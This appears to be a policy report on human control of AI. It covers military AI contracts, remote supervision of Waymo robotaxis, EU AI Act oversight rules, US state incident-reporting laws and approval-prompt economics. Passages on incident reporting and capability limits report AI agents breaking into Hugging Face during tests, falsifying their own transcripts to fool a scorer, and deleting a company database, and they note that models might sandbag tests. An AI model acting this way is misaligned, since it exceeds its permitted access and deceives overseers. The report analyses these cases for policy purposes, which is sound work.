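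In the court papers, the government also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no access that would let it do so once Claude was running on the military's systems. If that is correct, Anthropic could set terms in advance and train Claude to behave in certain ways, but it couldn't intervene in a particular strike.

The Pentagon has a strong case against a remote off switch. Soldiers could die if a supplier disabled their software during an operation, and elected governments are accountable for military decisions in a way that companies aren't. This case is weaker against limits that both sides agree on beforehand, since a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. Anthropic also had reason to want more than a promise of lawful use, because Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons if they pass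 senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

The June memorandum settled much of this in the Pentagon's favour. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) presents the memorandum as a response to the dispute.

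This shifts control from the developer to the operator. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. But removing the developer's power to intervene doesn't give commanders more time to review targets. It may slow some repairs, because a developer that finds a dangerous fault would need approval before making a major change.

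### What the United States and China have put in writing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

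US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's phrase is in writing, but it covers AI in general and comes from China's own account of the meeting.

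The two governments have made a narrower commitment in writing. In their accounts of a November 2024 meeting between Xi and President Biden, both said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would put a similar rule into US law, banning the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch but not to help choose nuclear targets.

Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but "involved" is an even looser standard than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since a commander who approved a target after a few seconds would count as involved. Either country would also struggle to verify compliance, because a strike looks the same from outside whether someone reviewed the target for an hour or approved it immediately.

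## Remote supervision of driverless cars

Outsiders can check far more about driverless taxis than about air strikes. Robotaxis are unusual because their operators deliberately removed direct human control, and in California they needed a permit to do so. Waymo, the largest US operator, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By its own figures, its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, even though nobody is ready to take the wheel.

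### From safety driver to remote adviser

Companies usually begin testing with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles this way before the company can get a permit for driverless testing. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one.

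Once driverless vehicles operate without a safety driver, people assist them remotely. Seven companies described this work in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its remote staff can give a truck information or advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate it. Waymo's staff also advise. When Waymo's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of human agents. One of them answers a question or suggests a path, which the software can reject, and then returns to the pool. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and Waymo wrote that the software resolves most requests before an agent answers.

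No Waymo agent continuously watches a car. A safety driver can catch a mistake that the software hasn't detected, but a remote adviser mostly can't, because the request for help has to come from the software making the mistake.

Besides giving advice, Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

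The difference between steering a car remotely and advising its software matters partly because of delay. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 65 mph, a car covers about 24 feet in 250 milliseconds, so someone steering from abroad would be reacting to an outdated image. At 10 mph, it covers less than 4 feet. An adviser can tolerate more delay as long as the software checks the advice against what the car's sensors currently detect.

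### How many cars each adviser covers

Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, compared with one safety driver per car. The same ratio can't be calculated from the letters from Waymo's rivals.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Vehicles per agent on duty |
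|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise, and move a stopped car at 2 mph in rare cases | About 43 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | No staff number given |
| Zoox | Advise and suggest a path | No staff number given |
| Aurora | Advise | No staff number given |

There is no earlier staffing figure for Waymo to compare against, but its fleet has grown. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports a later recall of 4,000 vehicles. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would cover about 57 vehicles. Waymo would need about 93 agents to keep the February ratio.

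A rising ratio doesn't necessarily mean worse support, because the workload also depends on how often the cars need help:

*time agents spend helping = miles driven × requests per mile × time per request*

Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week in February, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen, so the same staff could support more driving. Outsiders can't check this because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

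The agents' workload depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how often the cars need an answer. Suppose each answer takes an agent a minute. If the cars needed one every 100 miles, each agent would handle about 30 requests in a nine-hour shift and spend most of it waiting. If they needed one every 10 miles, each agent would handle about 300 and be busy for five hours. If they needed one every five miles, 70 agents couldn't keep up.

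### When remote help fails

Waymo and the other companies say their software would ignore dangerous advice. A case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, casts doubt on this. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, even though the car had its own sensors at the scene. *Remote Back Seat Operators* asks whether delay played a part and whether the agent had a US driving licence, since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local one.

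Remote support can also fail when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals better.

An event like this leaves no spare capacity in a shared pool of staff. If 500 cars requested help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about four minutes to reach the last car, and by then the stopped cars could be blocking each other. Hiring for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, so reducing the number of cars that need help makes more sense, as Waymo's update should do. Zoox says it also takes robotaxis out of service if its remote staff are overstretched.

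San Diego's transit agency cited the San Francisco outage when it objected to Waymo's expansion, because stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, approved the expansion anyway in August. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that road safety is the DMV's responsibility and that the objection was outside the commission staff's authority. The staff had asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions. But cities have no veto, so people blocked by a stopped robotaxi have little direct say in whether robotaxis operate there.

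### The safety record

In its letter, Waymo says its cars drove 127 million miles with no driver and had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In August, it raised the claim to 16 times fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* (2026). That is a reduction of about 94%, which can be compared with the earlier 90% if both figures use the same definition.

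Waymo produced these comparisons and benefits from them, but outsiders can check part of the evidence. US companies must report driverless crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo doesn't ask the agency to keep its crash descriptions confidential. Comparing drivers in the same areas is also much fairer than using a national average, which would include rural roads where Waymo doesn't operate.

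It is harder to choose a fair group of human drivers for comparison. In June, two senators criticised Tesla for comparing its new vehicles with the entire US fleet when it promoted its driver-assistance software, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, so some of their safety advantage may come from better brakes and airbags, though these could hardly explain a tenfold difference.

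The evidence on deaths is much weaker. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, there would be only one or two deaths in 127 million miles, too few to tell whether Waymo's cars are better at avoiding them.

The figures also don't show that removing the safety driver made the cars safer, since Waymo compared its cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars under supervision. They do suggest that a system can do much less harm than the people it replaces even when nobody directly controls it. Crash rates also leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus or blocking a trolley line.

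### Crash reports, recalls and permits

Companies reported 927 crashes involving driverless cars to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021, they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals cover every company and include crashes that other drivers caused, so they can't be used to judge the risk without the number of miles driven.

When a fault affects many cars, the company can recall them, which for a software fault usually means an update. Waymo recalled vehicles in May after one slowed for a flooded road but didn't stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The fleet's sixth recall, of 4,000 cars, followed 13 incidents at closed freeway construction zones. One update can correct every car, whereas retraining can't correct every human driver. But a bad update can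 also give every car the same fault.

Permits give the state a stronger form of control. In August 2023, cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, but it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead.

That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. According to InsideEVs, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its vehicles weren't safe for public operation and the company hadn't initially disclosed all the video. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. The case shows how much a regulator depends on the operator's records, even for a crash on a public street.

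The April 2026 rules give the DMV less drastic options. It can reduce a fleet, exclude certain roads, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has fixed the problem. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger.

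Companies must now report immobilisations too. Previously, the DMV had learned about stranded cars from social media and the news. But the definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. It seems to exclude a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while waiting for advice, then continues by itself. The rules may therefore miss some of the failures most useful for judging remote support.

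The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, effective 11 November, after three of the company's cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles, and that earlier corrective measures hadn't stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

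Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets, although the order covered only California. The California halt was the company's second on the state's freeways that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction, which doesn't cover city streets, will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

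The DMV acted within six days of the Route 101 incident, before anyone was hurt there. In 2023, it suspended Cruise only after a severe injury. Two cases can't prove that the new powers led the DMV to act earlier, but a regulator is probably more willing to close one type of road than to shut down a whole service.

### What transfers to software agents

A robotaxi has a narrow task that stays the same from one trip to the next, and the DMV approves the places and conditions in which it may drive. Evidence from millions of past miles therefore helps predict how it will drive the next one. A software agent may edit a file, send an email and change a customer's account within a minute, and a good record of editing files is weak evidence that it will handle customer accounts well.

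Regulators can also count what robotaxis do. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. There is no comparable public count of software agents' actions to compare with their failures.

A robotaxi that loses its connection can usually pull over. Stopping isn't always safe, as the San Francisco outage showed, but it is a reasonable default. An AI agent can stop faster than any car, but if it stops halfway through moving records between two databases, it may leave errors in both. Its operator can prepare for this by making such changes take effect only once they are complete.

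The permit is harder to copy for AI agents, because a business generally doesn't need one to let an agent change its customers' records. The DMV could take Waymo off the freeways because Waymo needs its permission to drive there. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but not to an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. An employer could still use the same approach internally, by letting an agent work on live data only after a set number of supervised tasks and withdrawing that permission for one type of work when the agent makes a serious mistake.

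## Laws and commitments that require oversight

Businesses rarely need a permit for their AI agents, because most new AI laws regulate developers rather than operators. These laws require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Among the main laws and commitments, only Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use, and it doesn't apply yet.

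| Instrument | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can oversee, override and stop | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules on the most advanced general-purpose models | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports; the Commission can inspect a model or restrict its sale | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
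| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework and incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary safety teams, outside auditors and standards for internal controls | Deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

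The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions about them, such as the refusal of a loan.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its purpose, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams or assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. A general coding agent usually belongs to neither group, so Article 14 wouldn't have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The Act also excludes purely military systems.

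According to the European Commission's text of the article, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that enables overseers to understand it well enough to monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, the deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

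The requirement on automation bias looks the hardest to enforce because it concerns awareness, which an inspector can't test as directly as a stop button. A provider might claim to have met it by putting a warning in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The coding experiment described earlier suggests that this gap matters. Participants knew the automatic checks were limited and still missed most silent defects, but they did better after seeing their own mistakes.

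Article 14 requires advance human confirmation in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face to a database, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities, which are among the most likely users.

A second check helps less than it may seem to. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of false matches, two will catch 64% (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). But both reviewers see the same pair of faces, so a false match that fools one will often fool the other, and the true gain is probably smaller.

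### The delay

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law and was published in the Official Journal nine days before the deadline. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, 16 months later than planned. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, a year later than planned.

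The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Some delay is reasonable, because a company can't easily prove compliance without standards or an authority to assess it. But many of these systems are already in use, so the people they affect will wait longer for protection.

Many existing systems will be exempt from the rules even after those dates. If a company lawfully sells one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that launches a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 could sell identical copies for years. AI products change often, so many will lose this exemption, but the exemption still gives companies a reason to launch early and put off redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities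 must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The same regulation relaxed a duty that directly affects overseers. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI-literate. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy.

### Should the law require approval of every action?

There are strong arguments against a stricter law that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic's paid testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Approving the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's Codex example would take nearly 28 hours at ten seconds each. The person who clicked "allow" may also take the blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complains that too many people regard human oversight as a panacea.

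Requiring approval limits damage even when the approver is careless, because the agent has to wait, but this only makes approval better than having no check at all. In the first section's hypothetical company, the agent performed 20,000 actions a week, 0.5% of them harmful. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each approval can review 4,800 actions in a 40-hour week, including about 24 harmful ones. If she misses them as often as the paid testers did, about 21 will get through. The automatic monitor in that example let through only five, while the agent performed all 20,000 actions.

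The evidence counts against requiring approval for every action, but not for a few important ones. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% looked irreversible, so a rule limited to those would require about one approval for every 125 actions. People also have information that an automatic check lacks, such as whose files they meant.

The narrower rule seems clearly better and fits Article 14's principle that oversight should match the risk. Its weakness is that someone has to recognise beforehand that an action is irreversible, and an agent can misjudge this, as the one at PocketOS apparently did. A law could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by naming the types of action that need approval, such as deleting a volume, and requiring the hosting company's system to block them until they are approved.

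### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, can do many kinds of task. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones, and a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks these developers must address, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

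These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's power to inspect may matter more than the fines. *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the same access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the inspectors did. These inspections don't require the developer's consent, unlike METR's reviews.

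The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it may count against some of the people who know these models best.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence shows, at first sight, a breach of the Act. The power covers the sale of a model in the EU. It wouldn't by itself stop a company from running the model on its own computers in California, where the danger would lie if the agents causing trouble were internal.

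The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, also has limited staff. Before its enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The first requests for information went to more than 30 developers, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Zhang Ying, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary. On those figures, there is roughly one safety specialist per developer.

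### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The Commission's first major challenge concerns the AI agents that broke into outside systems during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

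On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Zhang Ying points out that its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before their release. On this reading, a model that OpenAI never sold in Europe isn't a general-purpose model under the Act, no matter how dangerous it is.

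People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. How strong that argument is probably depends on which model was involved. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to an internal-only research model, for which the exemption looks strongest. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. If a model was already on sale in the EU at the time, its developer had to assess and reduce its risks, and testing it again wouldn't obviously suspend that duty.

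A second, weaker argument against the exemption is that it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains, and these agents reached the real world. However, that exception seems aimed at companies that deliberately test a product outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both intended to keep their agents in a simulation.

The exemption has a good purpose, since researchers need to study dangerous behaviour without meeting every rule for a finished product. A company that feared a fine for every test that went wrong might also test less. But a law that applies only once a product is sold does not cover developers' internal use of unreleased models, which is some of the riskiest use. Requiring companies to report accidents during research would close much of that gap without restricting the research.

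### Three state laws and a voluntary accord

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. SB 53 therefore covers internal use more extensively than the EU's rules do, although the developers write the assessments themselves.

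A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. The fine is small for these companies. For one with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold as California's law, and the state has already opened registration for the developers it covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The main difference is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

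Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits could address a weakness in the California and New York laws, under which the state relies mainly on what companies write about themselves. How much they help will depend on what the auditors can see. An auditor who read only the published framework and internal policies would probably have missed the unmonitored agents on Anthropic's computing cluster.

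The main federal instrument is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

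The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist. The Accord's clearest advantage is that they will also start at least a year before Illinois's first mandatory audits. Its weakness is that it is voluntary and carries no statutory fine, although breaking a public promise to the White House could still hurt a company that wants government contracts.

### What the Hugging Face break-in would have triggered

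OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Only the EU's rules and California's law were in force at the time, but New York's law can be applied hypothetically to the same facts.

| Law | Who would receive OpenAI's report | Deadline if the clock started on 20 July | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Probably |
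| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | Doubtful |
| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | 23 July | Doubtful |

Illinois defines a critical safety incident in the same words as the other two states, so the same doubt applies there. Article 14 would require nothing, because the agents weren't part of a high-risk system. The Accord's two deadlines concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls, not incident reports.

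*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the break-in may not have been reportable in the United States. The state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm of at least bodily injury. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and that the incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

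When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later found that some had falsified their own transcripts, which makes the first condition easier to meet, though the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. The second condition also seems arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and not deception. The third is still the hardest to meet, because these laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and this attack caused no physical harm and limited financial harm.

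According to Arnold and Llerena, a mandatory report might have contained little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI's voluntary technical report was far more informative. But a company that expects bad publicity may be less open next time, so the value of this report does not show that a law is unnecessary.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents and notes that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. For the Hugging Face incident, that deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable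 but that future ones may not be.

The Commission confirmed that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, though the two were in contact about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv notes that the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report. It's therefore hard to say whether OpenAI broke the rule.

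All these deadlines also start only when the company notices the incident. OpenAI's would have started nine days after its agents got into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's about three months after its earliest incident. A 72-hour deadline gives companies no reason to look harder for incidents, since they don't have to report the ones they never find.

Arnold and Llerena want states to require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, starting with simple reports and following up with fuller ones. They would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that the companies that look hardest for problems aren't put at a disadvantage. They also want agencies to be able to investigate and share what they learn. Some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what companies tell them about internal use, so a warning sent to one state office might not reach other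 agencies.

### The fight over the next laws

Enforcement in Europe faces pressure from industry and Washington. Companies say the AI Act forces them to spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, fears the US government will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. That fear may soon be tested, because the first two investigations would both be of American companies.

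In the United States, the debate is over whether a federal law should add to state laws or replace them. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

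Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard is much harder to meet than the ones for the Commission's emergency power or the power California used to take Waymo off its freeways. It would protect developers from a government that wanted to punish them, which Anthropic has reason to worry about after its dispute with the Pentagon. But the government would often find it hardest to prove the risk when the need to block a model was greatest. Even OpenAI was slow to learn of its agents' attack in July, and a government lawyer would have known less about it than OpenAI did.

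Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Even before any bill passes, committees could use subpoenas to demand internal records that companies have chosen not to publish.

The results don't necessarily mean that voters demanded stricter AI laws. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well, and considers strong legislation much more likely now. A bill would still need President Trump's signature, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

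### Proposals to limit capability

Oversight laws do not limit how capable developers can make their models. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

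A cap would address a problem that the other instruments mostly do not. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that the models' limited capability has been the main protection so far, a cap would preserve that protection until oversight improved.

Capability is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't require an agreed definition of intelligence.

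Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued against relying on perplexity as a measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he says that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its text prediction, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became far more capable.

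Kaplan's last objection is especially serious for human control because OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded break-outs. A limit that encouraged more reinforcement learning could make agents harder to control without changing their official capability score. Tests of what agents can do, such as how long a task they can complete or whether they can escape a sandbox, would measure the risk more directly. But these tests are slower and more expensive, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly.

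Neither company has a binding agreement yet. A developer that stopped at a limit while its rivals continued would lose business without making the world much safer, so a workable agreement would need a way to verify that everyone had stopped. The Commission's right to inspect models could help verify this for developers that sell in Europe, but the three state laws and the Accord give US authorities no comparable power.

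## Why companies and governments tighten or loosen control

Laws explain only part of how closely people supervise AI. Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automatic check, and Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours, though no law required either change. An operator's choice depends largely on who gains from less oversight, who bears the harm, and who can see that something has gone wrong.

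| Case | Who gains from less oversight | Who bears most of the harm | Who can see a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and business agents | The operator and its staff | The operator, and often its customers | The operator, and customers who lose something |
| Developers' internal agents | The developer | The developer at first, possibly the public later | Almost only the developer |
| Cybersecurity tests | The tester | Outside organisations | The victims, if they notice |
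| Military targeting | The military | People at or near the target | Anyone can see the damage, but only the military can see the review |
| Driverless taxis | The operator | Passengers and other road users | Anyone on the street |

Control has held up best where outsiders could see a failure and someone could make the operator stop. California took Waymo off its freeways within six days of an incident that hurt nobody. By contrast, Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for some contractors for eleven months, and nobody outside the company could have known. Visibility alone isn't enough. People around the world learned of the strike on the school in Minab, but the families there can't vote against the US government. This pattern rests on too few cases to prove a general rule.

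Governments have mixed incentives because they both regulate AI and use it. California loses little when it closes a road to robotaxis. The Pentagon gains speed from lighter review and bears little of the harm when it hits the wrong target. The EU's delay of Article 14 gave companies that sell high-risk systems more time and made job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection.

### What it costs to read a prompt

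Suppose a programmer who costs her employer $100 an hour reads 100 approval prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each. The reading takes about 17 minutes and costs about $28, or 28 cents per prompt. It pays for itself only if:

*share of dangerous actions caught × expected loss per prompt > cost of reading one prompt*

The expected loss from a prompt is the chance that it is dangerous multiplied by the damage the action would do. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the expected loss has to exceed about $2 per prompt for the review to be worth its cost. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, each dangerous action would have to do about $20,000 of damage on average.

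| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Expected loss per prompt needed to justify review |
|---|---|---|
| Paid tester after 50 prompts | 5% | $5.56 |
| Average paid tester | 13.6% | $2.04 |
| Careful reviewer who takes 30 seconds (hypothetical) | 50% | $1.67 |
| Average paid tester on top of auto mode | 0.6% more than auto mode alone | $49 |

The careful reviewer is better value than the average tester, even though she takes three times as long. Few operators will pay for both kinds of check, because a person adds so little to auto mode (last row). Many users also pay nothing extra for the automatic check, because in August Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its individual and Team plans for the computing the check uses.

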